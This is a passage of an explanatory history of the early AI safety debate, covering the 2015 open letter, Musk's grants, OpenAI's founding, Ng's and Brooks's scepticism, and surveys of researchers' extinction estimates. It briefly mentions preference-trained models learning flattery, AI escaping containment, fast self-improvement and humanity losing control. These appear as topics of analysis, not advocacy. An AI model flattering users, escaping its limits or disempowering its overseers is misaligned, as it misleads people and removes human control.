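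The letter is so broad that its signatures are hard to interpret, as GiveWell found. They do show that by 2015 a leading researcher could call for safety work without embarrassment, which was new. The document's short-term section mentions race, class and gender, but only in connection with automation and incomes. It does not mention discrimination by software, although the first workshop on fairness in machine learning had taken place a month before the letter appeared.

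### Who got the $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January, four days after the letter. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He had been worried for months and had spoken in San Juan, so the letter alone can hardly have persuaded him, but it let him present the money as support for a scientific consensus. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

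Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round, and GiveWell put their combined requests at nearly $100 million. On 1 July, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. About one application in eight succeeded, and grants averaged roughly $190,000 for up to three years.

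Three projects were to teach machines to learn people's preferences by observing human behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received money to make AI systems explain their decisions, and a researcher at MIRI received money to study how to align superintelligent systems with human interests. Another project was about AI's effects on the economy. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together.

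The first round's $7 million, spread over three years, came to about $2.3 million a year. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had roughly $1 million a year, so the round about doubled the money available, if every project counts as part of their field. The two universities' centre received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The field was still tiny. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), this grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human machines.

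Open Philanthropy called the competition the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was impressed by the applicants but recorded some problems with the process. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered dropping out because so much paperwork could bring so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might explain why deep learning, the method behind recent advances on ImageNet and Atari games and soon behind AlphaGo, was under-represented among the winners.

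### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies favourable to new technology, became the most visible opponent. On 30 June 2015, the day before the institute announced the grants, ITIF held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were really a threat. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists the panellists as Russell, Veloso, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, ITIF's president Robert Atkinson and MIRI's director Nate Soares. Russell and Veloso were both grant recipients.

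The panellists disagreed less than the question suggested. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes Soares: "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He complained that people spent billions of dollars a year making machines more capable and very little making them pursue human goals. Russell added that people often cannot agree on values, which makes the right goals hard to specify. According to ITIF (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening.

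Six months later his foundation nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking, for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Other nominees included campaigners against "killer robots". The "alarmists" won in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote (ITIF, 2016). Atkinson told The Independent (*'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*) that neither man was personally a Luddite, but that they had contributed to "feverish hand-wringing". He also granted that few people invested as much in AI as Musk did.

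WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) called it odd to give a "Luddite" award to a man whose company had just made progress towards reusable rockets. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, on a computing society's blog, called the exercise "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good. Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI" in their document, arguing that AI researchers have a duty to ensure their work benefits people.

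Atkinson had a fair point about the talk of demons, since even the letter's careful wording did not prevent the headline about killer robot armies. But he did not object to the research proposed in the letter, and the damage he predicted did not follow, since investment in AI grew enormously over the next decade.

### OpenAI

In December 2015 Musk helped start OpenAI, an AI laboratory. Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) describes it as a research company with a billion-dollar endowment and Musk as its co-chairman. The other co-chairman was Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. The billion dollars was a total of pledges, and OpenAI later wrote that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The money it received was still many times the budget of any institute that studied AI's risks.

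Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how fear of AI contributed to its founding. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him extreme mental stress, because he thought it would be very bad if that company won.

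The takeoff debate also affected the laboratory's plans. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, responded to an article arguing that publishing everything could help a reckless group build an unsafe AI, which might then improve itself very quickly. He suggested that OpenAI share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

Both sides chose emails that suited their case, so the emails don't fully explain anyone's motives. They do suggest that the founders worried at least as much about who would control AI as about whether anyone could control it. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a fellow founder, told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control of a general AI. Musk left the board in 2018. Most safety researchers hoped that worry about AI would lead to caution, but it had also helped to create another competitor in the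 race to build it.

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found after less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal that summer in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

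### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another private meeting, at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to Puerto Rico. LeCun, Musk and Bostrom attended. The participants produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. Most dealt with research and ethics, and one of these was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The last five, on longer-term issues, covered what the 2015 letter had left out. In them the participants named existential risks, called for strict controls on self-improving AI, and stated that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

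The wording also made these principles easier for people with different views to accept. One principle requires efforts against catastrophic risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", which even someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept. Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, which doesn't commit anyone to a forecast. The principles were also voluntary, and no one was responsible for checking whether companies followed them.

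The institute's later statements left less room for disagreement. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the 2015 letter. LeCun did not sign the 2025 statement.

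## Whether it was too early to start: Andrew Ng's Mars comparison

The researchers who signed the 2015 letter agreed that safety work was worth doing, but the letter left open how soon anyone should start preparing for superintelligence. Andrew Ng thought it was far too early. He had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years people might live on Mars and be dying of pollution there, he said, but he saw no productive way to work on that now.

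Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng did not object to committees studying killer robots but did not want to sit on one. He was less relaxed in his Quora answer to *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he wrote that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

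### What the comparison claimed

Ng was making three independent claims, one of them about timing. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know which. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and gave machine translation as evidence. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

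Ng also claimed that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Even if the problem was far off, that alone wouldn't make work on it useless. Engineers can design a flood barrier for a storm that may not come for a century, because they already know how water behaves. But nobody in 2015 knew what kind of program a superintelligence would be, so researchers might have spent years on the safety of a design that nobody would ever build.

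Finally, Ng thought job losses were the bigger worry. He expected AI to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and in 2016 he predicted this would begin within a couple of years. He suggested a basic income or, since he doubted the United States was ready for one, paying people to study. His argument about job losses concerns priorities and has little bearing on when safety research should begin. Moving mathematicians out of safety research would also not necessarily do much to help displaced workers.

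Overpopulation is also a poor model for a fast takeoff, because it builds up over decades, which would give colonists time to respond. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a machine turning evil, but Ng's doubts about whether useful work could be done so early still apply to it.

### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave fuller reasons for thinking the danger was remote. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, he argued, but it did not give a machine goals or an understanding of what a cat is.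 Even iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which he considered perhaps the most purposeful robot in use, treated a person like any other obstacle.

Brooks (2015) explained in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* why people overrate such machines. People see a program perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task. Chess programs could beat any human but could not explain to a pupil why one kind of move is better than another. A network that correctly labelled a photograph of a baby might give the same label to a collage of baby body parts.

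When a person does one task well, we can usually infer what related tasks they can do. In *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions*, an October 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, Brooks gave the example of a stranger in a foreign city who gives sensible directions and can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. But a program that captioned a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee, or whether a three-month-old can play. Brooks also distrusted extrapolation. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music and photographs.

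All this is a good reason not to infer from AlphaGo that general AI was close, but a weaker reason to think it was centuries away. In the 2014 article, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. He concluded that no one knows and that people just guess, which would make his own estimate, "most likely, centuries", a guess as well.

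Brooks had a more direct argument for waiting. He thought superintelligent machines would not arrive suddenly in a world otherwise like the present one. People would first live with less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and would change both the machines and their surroundings along the way. Christiano also expected weaker systems to come first, but thought this period might last only a few years.

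### The case for starting early

Two months before Ng's interview, Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, had answered the objection that it was too early to start. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum, he wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. He conceded that the technical problem might look easier after more AI research, and that the world might solve it quickly once the danger was near, as it had with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

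Stuart Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that if astronomers saw an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also answered the Mars comparison, saying AI research was more like a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there. The correction is fair, since DeepMind and others were trying to build general AI and nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. But it doesn't fully answer Ng's claim that useful work was impossible, because planners of a Mars expedition know that people need oxygen, while safety researchers knew much less about the machine they were preparing for.

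By then people were also arguing about who was entitled to an opinion. Newspapers and blogs quoted Ng and LeCun as evidence that the people who built AI were not worried. In May 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It named ten prominent living researchers who had predicted a near-term leap in machine intelligence or warned of extreme risk, and also included Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The living researchers included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

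The list disproves the claim that no real expert was concerned. It can't show how common the concern was, because Alexander chose people who had expressed it. Not everyone on the list wanted precautions. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

Alexander also argued that the two camps disagreed less than the newspapers suggested. LeCun thought the danger very unlikely and very distant, but still wanted people to design precautions and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was widespread. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought even a small chance of disaster justified some effort. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, and that neither wanted panic or a ban. They still differed over whether researchers could deal with the problem when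 it came or a fast takeoff would leave them no time. David McAllester, a computer scientist on Alexander's list, took the danger seriously but expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good place to test safety methods, which would make an early start less urgent.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on each of Ng's claims. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous machine arrives within 10 years and a 50% chance that it arrives within 35, and that the chance rises evenly in between, by 1.6 percentage points a year. Making such a machine safe takes 20 years of work. The chance that it arrives before the work is finished is then

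$$\text{start now: } 10\% + 1.6\% \times (20-10) = 26\%$$

$$\text{start in 15 years: } 10\% + 1.6\% \times (35-10) = 50\%$$

Waiting nearly doubles the chance of being unready, although the machine is as likely as not to be more than 35 years away.

Starting now helps less if advanced AI arrives later, closer to Ng's dates, but it still helps. If the chance that advanced AI has arrived rises evenly from zero to 50% over 300 years, starting now leaves a 3.3% chance of being unready, compared with 5.8% for starting in 15 years.

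Both calculations assume that work done in the first 15 years is as useful as later work. If researchers have to throw some of it away, they finish later. With the original dates, the results are:

| Share of the early work that proves useful | Work finished in year | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 26% |
| Half | 27.5 | 38% |
| None | 35 | 50% |

The argument over when to begin safety research was mainly about whether early work could be useful, although Ng's remark about Mars drew attention to the timing. If such work was useless, starting early would be no better than waiting, whenever superintelligence arrived.

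Waiting also looks better if research becomes easier once there are real systems to test. If work that begins in year 15 takes only ten years, the chance of being unready falls from 50% to 34%.

### How quickly the capabilities came

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Ng's claim about timing could still prove true. But the evidence he and Brooks gave for it is now much weaker. Ng was right that progress would need new ideas. One of the most important was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It appeared in June 2017, just over two years after his interview and four months before Brooks published the Frisbee example. Language models now translate well between English and Chinese, although they still need to train on far more text than any person could read. They can also look at a photograph of people playing Frisbee and answer Brooks's questions about it.

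Legg had predicted a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He added that many people would not accept that it had happened, which describes the present argument over what to call current systems well. But this is only one forecast, and many earlier ones had failed.

Ng was also wrong about when jobs would be lost. Unemployment in the United States fell for almost four years after his prediction, though the national rate can fall even while particular occupations lose jobs.

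### Which early research proved useful

The results of some early research support Ng's argument. MIRI's mathematical work on programs that rewrite themselves has had little effect on language models, which companies do not build as self-rewriting programs. In 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority. Language models also superseded much of the work on inferring human values from people's behavior, because they learn a lot about what people value from text.

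The best evidence against Ng comes from a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Dario Amodei. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. The researchers had developed it on games and simulated robots before anyone had a capable chatbot.

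Research on the inner workings of neural networks developed similarly. Researchers first studied what individual units in image classifiers responded to, and later adapted their methods to language models. The 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also focused on the kinds of learning systems that already existed.

Ng was therefore right about much of the research that tried to describe a superintelligence directly, but wrong about research that used existing systems to study problems more powerful systems might have. A defender of Ng could reply that companies would have invented preference training anyway, because it made chatbots easier to sell. Preference training also rewards flattery, so it has not solved the original problem. In the terms of the invented example, the useful share was above zero, but nobody can say by how much. Starting early also gave researchers experience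 before the work became urgent.

### Ng and Brooks in 2025 and 2026

Ng has not become more worried about superintelligence. In his newsletter in February 2025, he welcomed the American government's emphasis on AI's opportunities and wrote that he preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety". He holds that safety depends on how people apply a technology, a view that fits a translation program better than an agent that chooses its own actions. In January 2026, he proposed a test for general AI that he hoped would reduce the hype. To pass, a computer would have to carry out several days of work tasks as well as a skilled professional would.

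Brooks still thinks people expect too much too soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed forecasts he had made eight years earlier. He had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas already in print, but he had no idea that it would be language models.

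Brooks's forecasts about robots looked pessimistic in 2018, but several proved too optimistic. No laboratory had shown a robot that could get around a cluttered home that had even one step. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects no robot to seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and no robot before 2050 to understand its own existence or that of other people the way a six-year-old understands humans.

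In August 2026, Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that technologies need over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake in all his earlier examples. His history is a useful check on forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is less relevant to Bostrom's argument, because a system inside one laboratory could be dangerous before businesses adopted it.

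The distinction between performance and competence still applies to language models, but in a different way. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for help adapting a program to Apple's chips, it gave him detailed instructions for functions that did not exist. He acknowledges that coding assistants have since made real progress, but calls coding a narrow field. In 2014 he called worrying about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time. He now expects the main competition over language models to be about mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". He is concerned with unreliable answers rather than escape, but both problems require engineers to limit what a system can do when its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour.

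## What surveys of AI researchers showed: Bostrom, Etzioni and after

Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers did not show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Bostrom had already tried to find out with a survey, and in 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran another, which he presented as evidence against Bostrom, though the two sets of answers are fairly close. Much of the argument about these and later, larger surveys concerns who replied and how the wording affected their answers.

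### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because people associated them with particular camps. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They later thought they should have specified whether "most human professions" in its definition meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

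Each respondent gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Then, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by (median) | Probability of existential catastrophe (mean) |
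|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figures depend heavily on people from the conferences on general AI, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. They had attended because they thought the field should return to building general intelligence, so it isn't surprising that they expected it soonest. Two-thirds of the replies came from attendees of events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. If each group counted equally, the average probability of catastrophe would be 14%.

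The most-cited authors are closer to what most people mean by leading experts. They were more optimistic, giving good outcomes a 60% probability and bad ones 21%, including the 8% for catastrophe. But an 8% chance of ending humanity's prospects is still high, and the estimate came from people who mostly did technical work and had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom.

Only 29 of them replied. The group's average would have been about 2% if the other 71 had all answered 0%, and between 16% and 17% if they had all answered 20%. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also declined to reply, so they pressed 28 people who had not answered. Three then did, and their dates were not consistently later than the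 others', but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. Few respondents, then, expected a takeoff within weeks, a possibility Yudkowsky had taken seriously.

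An earlier poll shows how much the audience and the wording can change the predicted dates. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a much stricter standard than "most human professions". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and 50 said it would never happen.

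### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. He complained that Bostrom's main source for the arrival of human-level AI was surveys of this kind. In March 2016 the AAAI, the professional society whose panel had discussed superintelligence in 2008–09, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

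| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between one decade and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Further off than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In an article for *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 92.5% of the fellows (the last two rows combined) placed superintelligence beyond the horizon. He concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

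The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that his results were what Bostrom's survey would have predicted. Etzioni's 25-year cutoff fell in 2041. The most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2050, and they thought superintelligence might take decades more. Most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well.

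A quarter of the AAAI fellows Etzioni surveyed said that superintelligence would never come, whereas only 4% of Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would never reach 50%. The difference in wording may explain some of the gap, since a person can expect HLMI and still doubt that anything far beyond it is possible. Etzioni may also have reached sceptics whom Bostrom missed.

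Even an accurate date would not have supported Etzioni's conclusion, because he hadn't asked about danger. A researcher who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2080 may still think it will probably kill everyone. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni used his reply as evidence that experts like him saw no threat. Bostrom, who did see a threat, thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The date does matter for deciding when to start work, which was the issue in the argument over Ng's comparison with Mars.

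Dafoe and Russell were right about this, though they oversold Bostrom's survey. They wrote that he had asked the people who should really know, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors replied, so more than half may be as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes far short of catastrophe. Etzioni had more replies from senior researchers, and a higher response rate, than Bostrom had from his most-cited group, but Bostrom asked the better question.

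Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly but did not address the missing question about danger. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and repeated that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, which he thought his article had provided. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

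### Every task or every job

Also in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, Dafoe and others surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. This avoided the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's sample, that some people were in it because of their interest in general AI. The survey received 352 replies, and the median respondent put a 5% probability on an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

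Grace and her co-authors kept the name HLMI but raised the standard. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that group's combined forecast reached 50% only after about 120 years.

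The two results are hard to reconcile. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job too. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it came about 75 years later. Reluctance to use the machines can't explain the difference, because respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. One possible explanation is that respondents asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, including one that would be among the last to be automated, while those asked about "every task" could easily answer without picturing a surgeon or a nursery teacher.

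The gap persisted in a later round with the same pair of questions. Discussing that round in *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then change little for several generations. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard, in which case neither date is a considered forecast.

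Smaller choices in how questions are asked and answers combined also affect the results. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Analysts then fit a complete curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment. Some later accounts give the 2016 forecast for AI doing every task as 2061, and others give it as 2058.

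A 2019 survey used another standard, machines that could collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an even chance of this by 2060, close to the 2016 result although the task was easier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their combined date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, so three years after AlphaGo, some experts were less impressed with the pace of progress. After ChatGPT, forecast dates moved sharply earlier.

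### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Some of the predicted dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and the most-cited authors gave it the same chance by 2024. No machine could do most human professions by either date. This doesn't count against the forecasts, since a 10% chance meant the respondents thought HLMI was unlikely by then.

The respondents' opinions about method are easier to judge. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let people choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came top, with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Those last three produced today's language models, and the questionnaire went out just as AlexNet was winning the ImageNet challenge.

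Grace's respondents also forecast particular achievements. They gave machines an even chance of translating as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages by about 2024, and of writing high-school history essays that would earn high grades by 2026. Language models could do both by 2023. The respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but none could by then. Like Rodney Brooks, they underestimated progress in writing and overestimated progress in robotics.

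A few hits and misses are weak evidence of whether the same people can forecast a superintelligence. Those forecasts concerned modest extensions of things that already existed, while the long-term questions concerned events without precedent. Müller and Bostrom warned that experts tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away whenever they are asked, and the median estimate in their own survey, 2040, was 27 years away at the time.

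One newer panel makes forecasts that can be checked sooner. It uses METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the time a skilled human would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and an even chance of eight hours by 2030. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037. Checking these benchmark forecasts can show who is good at judging the pace of progress, but not who is right about extinction.

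### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts repeated Grace's survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time with nearly the same questions. ChatGPT appeared between the first two of these rounds. The dates and the median answers about the worst outcome were:

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
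| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The forecast date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, and by twelve in the following year. AI researchers evidently had not expected what language models could do by 2023. This is a reason to distrust the dates from the earlier surveys, and a weaker reason to distrust the later ones, since people can overreact to a surprise.

The figures in the last column are hard to compare because the question's wording changed. The 2016 figure is for an "extremely bad" outcome if HLMI arrives, whereas the 2023 and 2024 figures are for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts also gave respondents different versions of the later question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reports a median answer of 5% when the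 question named no cause and 10% when it named people's inability to control advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, so naming that cause probably raised the estimates by bringing it to mind. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Critics saw a deeper problem with the framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He complained that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His refusal left a leading researcher's strong views out of the survey, just as Bostrom's survey did not include those of Dreyfus. Grace's team found that most groups of researchers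 replied at similar rates, but comparing people by country or career stage cannot show whether those who did not reply were less worried.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when published, which matters because the expected date had just moved by five years in a single year.

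When the question named no cause, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a moderate shift in opinion can double the median. The mean was much higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. He has a point on this question, and the median obscures it because 10% is only the midpoint of a very wide range of answers.

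People also shorten the question when they quote the answer. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). The question put to researchers also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs, and nobody knows how much of the 10% reflects those outcomes.

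The same respondents were split over the pace of AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one. They agreed more about research, and 72% wanted more work on AI safety. This fits the 2015 letter, which asked for research but did not ask for a change of pace.

The December 2024 date for machines doing every job was 2098, still 56 years after the date for every task.

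### An open question at University College London

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that surveys like these treat researchers as prophets by asking them for the probability of extinction, and leave no room for other worries. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 replies and sorted them into categories, placing some in more than one.

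| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3% figure for existential risk and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. An article by their colleague Ananya Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

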